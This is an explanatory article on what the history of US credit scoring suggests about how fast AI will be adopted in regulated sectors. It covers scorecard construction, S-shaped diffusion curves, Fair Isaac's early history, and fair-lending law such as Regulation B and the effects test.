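# Forecasting AI adoption in regulated sectors from the history of credit scoring

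## What credit scoring is and why it may help to forecast AI adoption

Credit scoring uses statistics to predict, from recorded facts about a borrower, how likely that person is to repay a loan. *Statistical Classification Methods in Consumer Credit Scoring* (Hand and Henley, 1997) defines it as formal statistical methods for sorting applicants into good and bad risks. The result is usually a credit score, a number used to rank people by their likelihood of repaying. Before such scores existed, lenders' employees made the same prediction from experience. The switch from employees' judgment to statistical scoring took about forty years in the United States, from the first commercial scoring system in 1958 to the automated approval of most mortgages around 2000.

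The history of credit scoring may help to forecast how long a regulated industry takes to use a machine that predicts better or more cheaply than a professional, and what sets the pace. Doctors, insurers and bankers all make predictions about individual people under legal supervision, and AI systems can now make many of the same predictions. Lenders faced an earlier, simpler choice about whether to use a machine's predictions, and left a long record of what they did.

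### Judgment and statistics

In judgmental underwriting, a person decides whether to make a loan by reviewing the application and the applicant's past debts, relying on experience and written guidelines. The US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) says that this work is slow and expensive, and that two underwriters may weigh the same fact differently. Guidelines also tend to work as hurdles, so an underwriter may reject an applicant whose debts exceed a set share of income without looking at the rest of the file. Under a scoring system, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

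Scoring also differs from judgment in its costs. A scoring system is expensive to develop, but a lender pays little more to apply it to a few million cases than to a few hundred. Scoring therefore suits card accounts and small personal loans, which are numerous and similar. The Federal Reserve still considered judgment the only practical approach for multimillion-dollar business loans, each of which has its own complications.

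It is harder to tell from public evidence how much better statistical models predict than human judgment does. The FDIC insures US bank deposits, and its *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter dating from 2007 in a manual for bank examiners, describes properly designed models as usually more reliable than judgment. But when the Federal Reserve asked for direct comparisons, it received few, because most of the data belonged to lenders and many of the tests were years old.

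### A worked scorecard

A scorecard assigns points to each possible answer for characteristics such as income, and an applicant's score is the total. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built a realistic scorecard from a public set of 150,000 borrower records. The table below shows five of its six characteristics, leaving out the number of property loans, which is worth between −8 and +3 points. The two applicants are fictional, and both start from 600 points.

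| Characteristic | Answers and points | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card and credit-line limits in use | up to 10%: +26; to 30%: +16; to 60%: 0; to 90%: −15; above: −27 | 25%: +16 | 95%: −27 |
| Monthly income | up to 3,000: −3; to 5,000: −2; to 7,000: 0; to 10,000: +2; above: +5 | 4,000: −2 | 4,000: −2 |
| Payments 30–59 days late, last two years | none: +8; one: −14; more: −29 | one: −14 | one: −14 |
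| Payments 60–89 days late, last two years | none: +3; any: −25 | none: +3 | none: +3 |
| Payments 90 or more days late | none: +6; any: −35 | none: +6 | none: +6 |
| **Score** | 600 plus points | **609** | **566** |

Suppose the lender sets its cut-off at 600 and refuses credit to anyone who scores below it. It accepts A and refuses B only because their card balances differ. An underwriter who turned down anyone with recent late payments would have refused both.

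Scoring works very differently from a loan officer's reasoning. For example, applicants who left their income blank, an entry not shown in the table, receive +2 points. That is more than people who reported a middling income receive, because applicants who left it blank defaulted less often than average in the data, and the lender doesn't need to know why. Thomas's *Consumer Credit Modelling* describes the philosophy behind scoring as pragmatic, because lenders wanted any information that improved the prediction and did not try to build a causal model. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the full six-characteristic card ranks them in the right order about 85% of the time.

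### How the points come from the odds

The points are rescaled logarithms. If p is the chance of repayment, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1 and an 80% chance means 4 to 1. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the same example in terms of default, where a rise in risk from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. A clerk can total a scorecard by hand because adding the logarithms of such factors is equivalent to multiplying the factors themselves.

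Logistic regression, which Thomas calls the most common approach, fits the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the applicant's answers:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w0 + w1X1 + w2X2 + … + wmXm

In a scorecard, each X is a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the ratio between how common an answer is among people who repaid and how common it is among people who defaulted. For one payment 30–59 days late, Poretschkin and Naeven found −0.882, so this answer was about 2.4 times as common among defaulters. The regression supplies the weight w. Working backwards from the published points gives a w of about 0.535 for this characteristic. A weight below 1 makes sense because late payments overlap with other warning signs on the card, and the model should not count the same evidence twice.

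The last step is a choice of scale:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Doubling the odds adds factor × ln 2 to the score. Poretschkin and Naeven set a doubling at 20 points, so the factor is 20 / ln 2, or 28.85. One late payment then lowers the score by 28.85 × 0.535 × 0.882 = 13.6 points, which rounds to the 14 in the table.

The offset is arbitrary. Lancaster University's student guide, *How to build a credit scorecard*, adds 500. The documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives an example in which 600 points stand for odds of 50 to 1. Poretschkin and Naeven built the card from records of 105,000 borrowers, of whom 7,018 defaulted, so the average odds were roughly 14 to 1. If 600 points stand for those odds, A's 609 points mean odds of about 19 to 1, or a 5% risk of default, and B's 566 mean 4.3 to 1, or 19%.

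A cut-off of 600 is therefore a business decision. It suits a lender that loses as much on one default as it earns on 14 good loans, and a lender with higher margins would set a lower one. Thomas points out that only the order of applicants matters for accepting or refusing them, because the lender chooses the cut-off from experience. But FDIC examiners also look for scores that banks can convert into accurate default rates, which banks need to price loans and estimate losses.

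Real scorecards are not much bigger than this one. The Federal Reserve put the typical number of characteristics at eight to fifteen. A lender may build a custom score from data on its own customers or buy a generic score from a vendor. Vendors build generic scores from the records of credit bureaus, which collect repayment histories from many lenders.

### Adoption, diffusion and decision authority

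A method can exist for decades before anyone relies on it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention is the development of a new method, and innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use it, and diffusion is the wider process by which adoption rises. In lending, a statistician who shows that past borrowers' records predict default has invented a method, and a finance company that buys a scorecard has adopted a product based on it.

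Adoption comes in degrees, though, and the most important difference is between advice and decision authority, a system's power to settle a case without a person. Some lenders give the score to an underwriter as one more fact, and some decide by the score alone. Many do something in between, using what the FDIC calls a cut-off band, a range of scores within which a person reviews the file. If the lender in the example reviewed everyone who scored between 590 and 610, it would still refuse B on the score alone, but a person would review A's application.

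Staff can also take back authority by deciding against the score, which is called an override. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, complained in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that some banks had excessive overrides. Such a bank counts as an adopter, but its scorecard may have little effect on its lending decisions.

So an adoption share is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. Nearly all firms can use a technology that settles only a small share of their decisions. Current AI figures show the same gap. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI took two years to reach adoption rates that the internet reached in about five. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5%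 to 3.5% of all working hours. Anthropic's figure better measures how quickly people try a tool, while the share of working hours is closer to measuring how much work has changed.

### What makes a sector regulated

Banking, medicine and insurance differ from, say, advertising in how the law treats them. The state licenses the people or firms that may do the work, makes someone liable for mistakes, has some control over the methods, and may require the decision-maker to give reasons.

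A bank is liable for its lending model even when it bought the model from a vendor. FDIC examiners hold the bank's management responsible for validation, an independent test of whether the model still ranks borrowers correctly. The bank also bears the commercial risk, since it loses money on bad loans when the model scores applicants too high.

Regulators differ in how they control methods. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before sale. Bank supervisors mostly check models after banks have started using them, and the FDIC's examiners leave validation to the bank and check that it has been done. In 1997 the OCC similarly required banks to validate their models and to comply with fair-lending law. The main rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It bars lenders from scoring people on race, sex or religion, and requires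 any system that considers age to be based on data and sound statistics. In Europe the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, although Poretschkin and Naeven find it unclear whether a simple logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

Regulation B also requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse action notice, which gives the specific reasons or explains how to obtain them. A points system makes the reasons fairly easy to identify. One accepted approach, which Sudjianto and Burakov describe, is to compare the refused applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark. B scored 43 points lower than A, entirely because of card balances, so card balances are the reason to give. A real lender would compare B with many such applicants, and the choice of group can change the answer. In one simulated case, the leading reason was a missed-payment record when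 the comparison group was a broad set of near-passing applicants, but card debt when the group had similar payment records.

Sometimes a standard-setter sets the pace of adoption. This is a buyer, payer or regulator whose approval of a method leads most firms to use it. For US home loans, the standard-setters are the mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-chartered companies that buy mortgages from lenders (Duke University, 2021). Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, economists at Rice University and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, report that lenders used the agencies' software to underwrite around two-thirds of US mortgages made in 2023.

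### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Forecasters often describe this with the logistic curve:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, the adoption share at which growth levels off. The date t0 is when the share reaches half the ceiling, and r is the speed per year. The equation can be rearranged as ln(share / (K − share)) = r(t − t0), so the log-odds of adoption, measured against the ceiling, rise in a straight line over time. Credit scoring uses the same log-odds transformation to convert the probability of repayment into points.

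Duration is usually measured as the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Adoption reaches 10% when exp(−r(t − t0)) = 9, at t = t0 − (ln 9) / r, and 90% when the same term equals 1/9, at t = t0 + (ln 9) / r. The difference is (2 ln 9) / r, or about 4.39 / r years, which is 29 years when r is 0.15 and a little over seven when r is 0.6.

Adoption data barely constrain the ceiling K while the share is far below it. Suppose two technologies both have r = 0.3, but one has a ceiling of 100% and t0 in year 20, while the other has a ceiling of 50% and t0 in year 17.7. In year 5, both are at 1.1%. In year 10, they are at 4.7% and 4.5%, a difference that no survey would catch. By year 30, they are at 95% and 49%. A forecaster who has only the first decade of data therefore needs other evidence to estimate the ceiling.

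### Forecasting from one past case

A forecaster can start from a comparable technology that has already finished spreading. The forecaster measures how fast and how far it spread, asks why, and adjusts for differences between the two technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reason this way from electricity, whose productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear because factories had to change their layout first. They expect AI to spread slowly in high-consequence work too, partly because regulation limits how fast it can be adopted.

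The alternatives to forecasting from the history of credit scoring are limited. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a study of how innovations spread through networks, finds few quantitative diffusion models made for AI. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) uses no past adoption curve. Its model predicts how many people own a product from ratings of qualities such as usefulness and ease of use. With ratings from the language model Opus 4.7, its average error was 7.1 percentage points, against 14.4 for a baseline that relied on the technology's age. But the model predicts the level of ownership, not how it changes over time, and it covers consumer purchases, which do not need a regulator's consent.

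Credit scoring fits the question more closely than electricity does, because it replaced a professional's prediction about a person in a supervised industry with a duty to give reasons. But it is only one case, so nobody can tell from it whether forty years is a typical adoption time or a fluke, or which of its circumstances made the difference. It also succeeded, and a forecaster who looks only at successes will set the ceiling on adoption too high, because methods that an industry tried and dropped leave no S-curve to measure. And a scorecard did one narrow task, while AI systems keep changing as firms decide whether to adopt them. The main remedy is to split the case into several. Lenders and insurers adopted much the same statistics at different times for cards, mortgages, small-business loans and insurance, and those differences give some evidence about causes, even if the cases share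 too much history to count as independent.

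## 1941 to 1974: the first statistical models and the lenders who used them

In the 1930s, before anyone derived such points from data, the Chicago mail-order firm Spiegel and a few American banks and finance companies gave applicants points for occupation, income, marital status, neighborhood and race, and extended credit to those whose total passed a threshold. Kiviat (2019), in *Credit Scoring in the United States*, reports that the designers chose some of these characteristics because they considered them signs of moral character.

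### Durand's study

David Durand, a doctoral student at the National Bureau of Economic Research, brought statistics to the problem in 1941. He gathered records of installment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies. In *How Risks Can Be Studied* (Durand, 1941), he divided the loans into good and bad and looked for the traits that best told them apart.

For this he used a chi-square test, which checks whether a trait is more common in one group than chance would explain. His *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing, Technical Edition* also applies discriminant analysis, then a fairly new technique, which combines many traits into one weighted sum. The weights that best separate the two groups are

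w = S⁻¹ (m_good − m_bad)

Here m_good and m_bad are the average values of each trait among good and bad loans, and S is a matrix of how the traits vary together within each group. A trait gets a large weight if the two averages are far apart and no other trait gives the same information. The result has the same form as a scorecard.

Durand found that the size of the down payment mattered more than the borrower's income, and that women were better risks than men. Kiviat writes that academics were interested but lenders largely ignored the work. Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, finds this understandable because the calculations took enormous effort before computers and most bankers could not follow them. Durand's study also had two limits that later scorecards shared. Separate samples of good and bad loans show which traits distinguish them, but a lender still needs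 its own default rate to turn points into odds. The samples also left out rejected applicants, since every loan had already passed some lender's screening.

### Fifty letters and one reply

William Fair and Earl Isaac had worked at the Stanford Research Institute in operations research, which grew out of military planning and uses mathematics to improve repeated decisions. In 1956 they founded Fair, Isaac and Company, now called FICO, in a San Francisco apartment with a borrowed computer and $400 each, according to FICO's *From Credit Scoring to Cloud Analytics* (2015). *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), the fullest history of the firm, draws on interviews with former employees and on company memoirs. Credit was only one of the founders' early projects, and they got the idea for it from their first scientific employee, Earl Follett.

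Fair Isaac wrote to 50 of the largest consumer lenders to explain how they could use statistics to estimate the odds that an applicant would repay. Only one answered, a subsidiary of American Investment, the country's fourth-largest consumer finance company. Consumer finance companies made small cash loans to wage earners at interest rates capped by state law. By 1958 Fair Isaac had built one scorecard for the St. Louis area and another for Louisiana, whose borrowers it treated as a separate population. By 1969 it had built seven scorecards, which covered American Investment's 800 offices.

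American Investment had more reason than most lenders to try credit scoring. In 1961 its president told the *New York Times* that its loan write-offs were only slightly less than its net profit of $7.1 million. A scorecard that prevented a tenth of those losses would have saved it about $700,000 a year before tax.

### Building a scorecard by hand

Fair Isaac had to build each custom scorecard from the lender's own paper files. An analyst and the lender's managers first picked a few offices that seemed representative. The analyst then looked for closed accounts, because only those had a final outcome, and recorded the application and later repayments for each. Good customers had repaid consistently and in full, and bad ones had missed payments or never finished paying.

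Most of these records were handwritten ledger cards in storerooms, and staff photographed them page by page. In July 1974 two analysts, one of them Larry Rosenberger, who later ran Fair Isaac, spent ten days photographing cards for Spiegel in small towns and suburbs across Pennsylvania, Kentucky, Indiana and Ohio. The teams mailed the undeveloped film to California and did not know whether they had a usable sample until it arrived.

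Next, people had to turn the pictures into numbers. From the late 1960s Fair Isaac kept a list of about 200 women in Marin County, north of San Francisco, who did this at home for 7 to 20 cents a file. They worked in groups of five, with one checking the other four. They looked up the code for each occupation or length of residence in thick binders, but every lender recorded late payments differently, so they also had to interpret the records. Other staff punched the codes onto cards for the computer. Fair recalled that a single deck of cards took weeks to prepare, and another analyst told Poon that getting the data into the model was 80% of the job.

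The analysts tested many characteristics, grouped the possible answers into a few classes, and kept the ten or twelve characteristics that together best separated good accounts from bad. They kept so few partly because a clerk had to add up the score. In early trials, clerks added reliably but had trouble multiplying, so the model had to be a list of whole numbers on a stiff card.

### The card at the counter

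A clerk asked the usual questions about job, home and bank accounts and added up the points for the answers. Fair Isaac advised lenders to keep the points secret so that applicants would not change their answers. On one scale from the 1970s, a score of 200 to 219 meant 10 good accounts for every bad one, 220 to 239 meant 20, and 280 or more meant as many as 160. The lender's managers chose the cut-off score, and could lend to the same number of people with fewer defaults or to more people at the same default rate.

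Fair Isaac later arranged the card so that a clerk could sometimes decide without paying for a credit bureau report, which cost about $1.25 in the mid-1970s. An example card in its 1977 customer newsletter has six rows that use only the application and two that use the bureau report. The bureau rows could add up to 26 points or subtract up to 50. With a cut-off of 170, a clerk could refuse anyone with fewer than 144 points on the first six rows, accept anyone with 220 or more, and order a report only for applicants in between.

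Loan officers sometimes overrode the model. Studies published between 1977 and 1983 found that officers were usually wrong when they accepted people the model had rejected. Rona-Tas is not convinced. A fair test would compare those borrowers with the ones who scored just above the cut-off, not with the average borrower. The studies also leave out applicants whom the model accepted but an officer refused, and nobody can know whether they would have repaid.

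### Who adopted scoring, and who did not

Large retailers, which sold goods on credit to millions of people, adopted scoring after the finance companies did. Montgomery Ward signed its first contract with Fair Isaac in 1960, had its first scorecard in 1962 and eventually used 26, each for a different region. One of its credit managers told Congress in the mid-1970s that the company had spent millions of dollars on the system over the previous decade. Its sales were $3.62 billion in 1974, about half of them on credit, so each million dollars spent on scoring equaled about 0.055% of that year's credit sales. Macy's and Bloomingdale's also adopted scoring in the 1960s. According to Rona-Tas, these stores had already computerized their stock and billing with help from operations researchers, and scoring was another use for the data.

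Banks first used scoring for credit cards at least 12 years after American Investment's first scorecards. National Mortgage Professional's *Mortgage technology and beyond ... Power investing* says that Fair Isaac built the first such system in 1970, for Connecticut Bank and Trust. FICO itself says the first was for Wells Fargo, in the early 1970s. Bank of America still took about a week to decide on a card application in the early 1970s, while staff read bureau reports and sometimes telephoned employers.

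Mortgage lenders did not use scoring until the mid-1990s. They probably had less to gain from it because, as Rona-Tas points out, a lender that can sell the house is more exposed to falling property prices than to a borrower who stops paying.

These histories don't report what share of lenders used scoring, or what share of credit decisions were made with it, for any year before 1979. The best measure of volume comes from Fair Isaac, whose staff celebrated coding their millionth credit application in December 1977. Savings are even harder to document. An analyst who spent five years there told Poon that he never saw the benefit stated in dollars. Fair Isaac counted the bad accounts avoided and assumed that 10% fewer bad accounts meant 10% less bad debt.

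### Why it took so long

The most obvious obstacle was the price of a custom scorecard, about $32,000 in 1976. A former salesperson admitted to Poon, "We were expensive for what we did." Poon compares that price with the finances of a small-town bank that made 776 loans and a profit of about $6,800 in a year in the late 1940s. Allowing for inflation, one scorecard would have cost the bank about two years' profit. Seven scorecards at the same price would have cost American Investment $280 per office. If a lender saved money only by not buying credit bureau reports, it would have had to decide 25,600 applications without one to recover the price of a scorecard. Large lenders had enough applications to do that, which helps to explain why they adopted scorecards first.

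Lenders lack data on refused applicants, a serious statistical problem known as selection bias. If a lender has always refused tenants without large savings, the tenants in its files will have repaid well, and a scorecard built from those files will be too generous to tenants in general. Rona-Tas argues that even lending to everyone for a while would not fully solve this, because different people apply when they know that nobody is checking.

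This made scoring's superiority hard to prove, though there is little sign that lenders rejected scoring because of it. As late as 1979, the researchers Chandler and Coffman wrote that nobody had reported a study comparing scoring with judgment, and most of the evidence came from Fair Isaac. A credit manager in 1965 could therefore doubt the sales pitch without ignoring good evidence.

Nobody could build a generic credit score for all lenders until bureaus held computerized records nationwide, and such a score arrived only in 1989. *The Narrative and the Algorithm* (Lipartito, 2011) explains that lenders had reason to withhold information about their customers, because rivals could use it to lure the best ones away. Bureaus were also slow to computerize. When Credit Data Corporation, a California bureau, computerized its Los Angeles files in 1965, this was unheard of, and by 1968 it had 20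 million Americans on its computers. Custom scorecards needed only one lender's files, and Fair Isaac's clearest argument for selling them was the high price of bureau reports.

Scarce computing also limited how many scorecards Fair Isaac could make. At first it rented time outside busy hours on other companies' machines, such as Standard Oil of California's, and it could not lease its own until the late 1960s. The shortage did not stop lenders from using the scorecards. American Investment's clerks, for example, needed only a card and a pencil.

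Record-keeping was a bigger problem than calculation. Speakers at trade conferences told lenders to save money by keeping as few records as possible, while Fair Isaac wanted them to keep more. When a small lender wanted a scorecard for a new kind of loan, Fair Isaac told it to lend for a while and come back with some experience.

Every account describes resistance from credit managers. Kiviat says they were reluctant to stop treating character as the basis of good lending, and Fair Isaac's early staff called these their missionary years. Banks also wanted to keep their discretion. In 1974 an industry representative told Congress that formal criteria would freeze lending into fixed molds.

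But Poon shows that many managers also had a sound business reason to reject a tool that only improved the selection of borrowers, because defaults were a small part of their costs. National City Bank of New York lost 0.30% of its average loan balances in 1953, so preventing a tenth of its losses would have saved 3 cents for every $100 outstanding. General Finance, another lender, spent $8.14 in 1947 to make, service and collect each $100 of credit. Managers also thought that good collection work did more than good selection to get loans repaid.

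Poon interviewed mostly people who built and sold scorecards, not the managers who rejected the scorecards. She relies on conference papers from 1942 to 1960 for the lenders' side, and most of these predate the first scorecard. Still, cost and low losses are the best-supported causes, because they also fit the order in which lenders adopted scorecards. Finance companies and retailers had many small accounts, and at least the first customer had heavy losses. Resistance from credit managers does not explain that order by itself, since retailers had credit managers too.

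Fair Isaac was also the only commercial supplier until 1974, when its first competitor, Management Decision Systems, opened. With six full-time office staff in the 1960s, it could not have supplied a whole industry, however keen lenders were.

### Slow adoption without regulation of the method

Very little of this delay came from regulators. State laws capped what lenders could charge, and Poon argues that the caps made managers concentrate on operating costs. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 barred mortgage lenders from refusing people because of race, religion or national origin, but mortgage lenders did not yet use scoring. Congress set no such limits on other consumer lending until it passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. Between 1958 and 1974, scoring spread to some finance companies and large stores but barely reached banks. A forecaster who blamed regulation alone for the slow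 spread of scoring from 1958 to about 2000 would therefore overestimate how much faster AI would spread without regulation.

Counted from 1941, when Durand published a workable method, the transition took nearly sixty years. But no one sold such a method until 1958. AI systems are already on sale, so 1958 is the better starting date for comparing them with credit scoring.

Some of the early causes of delay are also much weaker now. A hospital or insurer can buy a general AI model without first photographing its stored records or paying for a custom model. It still has to find out whether the system makes better decisions than its staff, and its records often lack outcomes for people it turned away or did not treat. If the costs the system would reduce are only a small part of the total, as defaults were at National City, the organization may reasonably decide not to adopt it.

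## 1970 to 1989: credit law and the spread of scoring among large lenders

Lenders used scorecards throughout the 1960s with no federal law governing them. In the 1970s Congress regulated the information that credit bureaus could sell and the grounds on which lenders could refuse credit, and the Federal Reserve wrote a legal definition of a sound scoring system. Most of the largest US lenders had adopted scoring by the end of the decade, so the 1970s are a good period for studying whether regulation slows or speeds the adoption of a new method.

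### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Congress became interested in credit bureaus because of a wider alarm about computers. Insurers, health care providers and government agencies began to computerize personal records in the 1960s, and in 1968 a House subcommittee on privacy heard from Harry Jordan, the president of Credit Data Corporation. According to Kiviat, committee members thought Jordan was joking when he said it took two minutes to retrieve any of the company's 20 million files. Jordan also told them that the company had no use for "qualitative opinion," which bureau agents had often collected since the nineteenth century by asking around about people's drinking and gambling as well as their debts.

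The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits who may obtain a credit report and requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate. Bureaus must also leave out most adverse information, such as defaults, after a fixed number of years. A lender that refuses someone because of a report has to name the bureau, so that the applicant can check the file and dispute mistakes. The Act does not require lenders to report anything, and in 2007 the Federal Reserve described reporting as voluntary.

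The Act also put extra restrictions on "investigative" reports, which contained material from interviews. Kiviat treats this as an early case of the government separating objective credit data from opinion. The restrictions made interviews more troublesome for lenders than payment records, which are easier to use in a scorecard.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

Lenders routinely considered an applicant's race into the early 1970s. Kiviat cites a points system that gave white applicants 7 points, Hispanic applicants 4 and Black applicants none. Credit managers could also turn women away because of their marital status, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022), which draws on the historian Josh Lauer.

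The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 began as a remedy for discrimination against women. In 1976, Congress widened it to prohibit discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, age, receipt of public assistance, and the use of one's rights under consumer credit law (White House file, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1976).

Age was a difficult case because younger borrowers tend to repay less reliably, which gave lenders a statistical reason to score it. Congress compromised by letting lenders count age only in a statistically sound scoring system that did not mark people down for being old. The Federal Reserve, which was already responsible for Regulation B, then had to define "statistically sound".

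### What counts as a sound scoring system

Regulation B sorts all methods of judging applicants into two kinds. A lender uses either an "empirically derived" and "demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system or a judgmental system. A scoring system evaluates applicants mechanically from their key attributes. To count as sound it must pass four tests, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022):

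1. The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period.
2. The purpose of the system is to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as cutting bad debts and operating costs.
3. The developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
4. The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it needs to, so that it goes on predicting well.

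The Federal Reserve first issued rules of this kind in 1977. When it reviewed Regulation B eight years later, the Federal Reserve Board (1985) proposed leaving the major provisions virtually unchanged because lenders, enforcement agencies and consumer groups generally thought they worked.

Any method that fails the tests is legally a judgmental system, even if it looks like scoring. Spiegel's points scheme of the 1930s would have failed because its designers chose the points without statistics. A fixed set of rules would fail for the same reason, however strictly a lender applied it. Lenders could still legally use a method that failed, but the main consequence was that they could not score an applicant's age.

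A lender could also buy a scoring system or build one from other lenders' data, but it had to validate the system on its own customers as soon as it had enough of them. A system that failed this check no longer counted as sound for that lender.

These tests were much easier for large lenders to pass. The Federal Reserve reports a traditional rule of thumb that a sample needs at least 1,500 bad accounts, though some researchers accept 300 or 500. If 5% of loans go bad, a lender needs 30,000 loans to find 1,500 bad ones. A small-town bank that makes 776 loans a year, like the one in Poon's history, would need nearly 39 years to find that many, and almost eight years to find 300. By then many of the loans would be too old to count as recent.

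### Scoring age

Regulation B defines elderly applicants as those aged 62 or older. A sound scoring system must give them at least as many points for age as the most favored younger group, and at least as many as the lender's own experience justifies. The Federal Reserve Board's (1976) proposal for the rule used the example of a lender that gives the most points for age to people between 55 and 60. That lender must give a 65-year-old at least as many points for age.

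The rule reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose that, based on its data, a lender would give 25 points to people aged 55 to 61 and 20 points to people 62 and over. The lender has to give both groups 25. On a scale where 20 points double the odds of repayment, the extra five points overstate the older group's odds by about 19%. The lender can still score age according to its data for everyone under 62.

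Underwriters have less freedom, since a lender using a judgmental system may consider age only where it bears on some other element of an applicant's creditworthiness, such as whether a salary will last as long as the loan. This comes from the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B from the Federal Reserve in 2011. Under the same interpretation, a lender that builds separate scorecards for different age groups, with elderly applicants in a narrow group of their own, is scoring age and must follow the rule on scoring age.

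On this one point, the law therefore gave statistical models more latitude than human judgment. No other prohibited ground has this exception. The Federal Reserve Board (2010) confirmed in testimony that lenders may not use race, color, religion, national origin or sex in a credit score, however well they predict repayment.

### The effects test

A scorecard that ignores race can still reject a larger share of Black applicants than white ones, for example because it gives renters fewer points. From 1977, Regulation B addressed this with the "effects test", now better known as disparate impact. The test came from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against hiring requirements that excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers and had not been shown to relate to the job.

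In credit, the test has two steps. If a neutral practice falls much more heavily on a protected group, the lender must show a legitimate business need for it. Even then, the practice is unlawful if the lender could reasonably have met that need as well by less discriminatory means. Statistical validation helps with the first step, since a lender can show that renting predicts default in its own data, while an underwriter has only a belief that it does. A scorecard is easier to challenge on the second step, because a critic can build another one and compare the two.

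The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in a rule dated April 22, 2026. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, it stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability and that the change was meant to match the regulation to the statute. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disagrees, arguing in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modeled the Act on *Griggs* and left the test alone through decades of amendments.

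The change took effect on July 21, and at least two lawsuits challenge it. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on October 29, according to a press release from NCLC, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Disparate-impact claims over mortgages remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own rules.

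### Why lenders might have welcomed the law

Regulation B gave scoring official standing. In 1965 a credit manager had only Fair Isaac's assurance that the method was respectable, but after 1977 the manager could show that the lender met a federal definition. Kiviat writes that the government presented scoring as consistent and free of human prejudice, and that this pushed lenders toward it to deflect accusations of discrimination. An undated trade article, BankersOnline's *The Regulation B Commentary Is Proposed*, reports that many lenders considered scored decisions easier to defend than judgmental ones if the system was valid.

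Adverse action notices gave lenders another reason to adopt scoring. Under Regulation B, adverse action includes refusing credit (unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer), refusing to raise a credit limit, and making an unfavorable change to one customer's account. A points system makes the required reasons easy to identify, whereas an underwriter has to put a general impression into words afterwards, and a colleague might give different reasons for the same refusal. The notice requirement remained after the 2026 changes, so it also applies to lenders that use machine learning.

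The law also barred lenders from using some variables that predicted repayment. Durand had found in 1941 that women were better risks than men, so a purely statistical scorecard might have given women extra points, but the Act forbade favoring either sex. Revalidating a scorecard required fresh samples, and for many years the Federal Reserve set no specific criteria for revalidation, so lenders had to guess how much was enough.

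A lender choosing between scoring and judgment would have cared about the difference in cost between them. Neither scoring systems nor underwriters could use race or sex, and lenders had to send notices whichever method they used. Of the main burdens, only revalidation applied to scoring alone. Regulation B even reduced one old obstacle to scoring by requiring lenders to keep records of credit applications, which Fair Isaac had spent years trying to persuade them to do.

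### The dispute over unexplained factors

The marketing scholar Noel Capon was the best-known critic of the view that statistical proof made a scorecard fair. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), he compared the points that retailers gave for two characteristics and argued that an objective system could still discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. In *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982), he objected that lenders scored applicants on factors with no explanatory link to repayment.

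Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard gives applicants extra points for leaving their income blank, though nobody would call an empty box a reason to lend. A refused applicant would also learn nothing useful from this rule, since leaving the box empty would not make them a better risk.

According to Rona-Tas, critics of scoring argued that a model scores applicants by category, while a person judges each one individually. They also said that people handle unusual cases and changed circumstances better, and that a person can give a causal explanation for a decision, which can help the applicant do better next time.

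Advocates of scoring replied that critics overrated human judgment. They argued that people can weigh only a few facts at once, and that loan officers are too pessimistic because their bosses scrutinize the bad loans they make but not the good applicants they turn away. A model, they said, applies the same rules to every applicant, and a lender can check that it leaves out forbidden factors. Their strongest argument was that if a loan officer can state a reason, a statistician can in principle add it to the model and test whether it predicts repayment.

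This reply answers the claim that officers know something models cannot use, but not Capon's complaint about factors that predict without explaining. Regulation B favored the industry on that question, since none of its four tests required an explanation. A lender had to show that a characteristic belonged in a statistically valid system, and the effects test applied only if the characteristic hurt a protected group.

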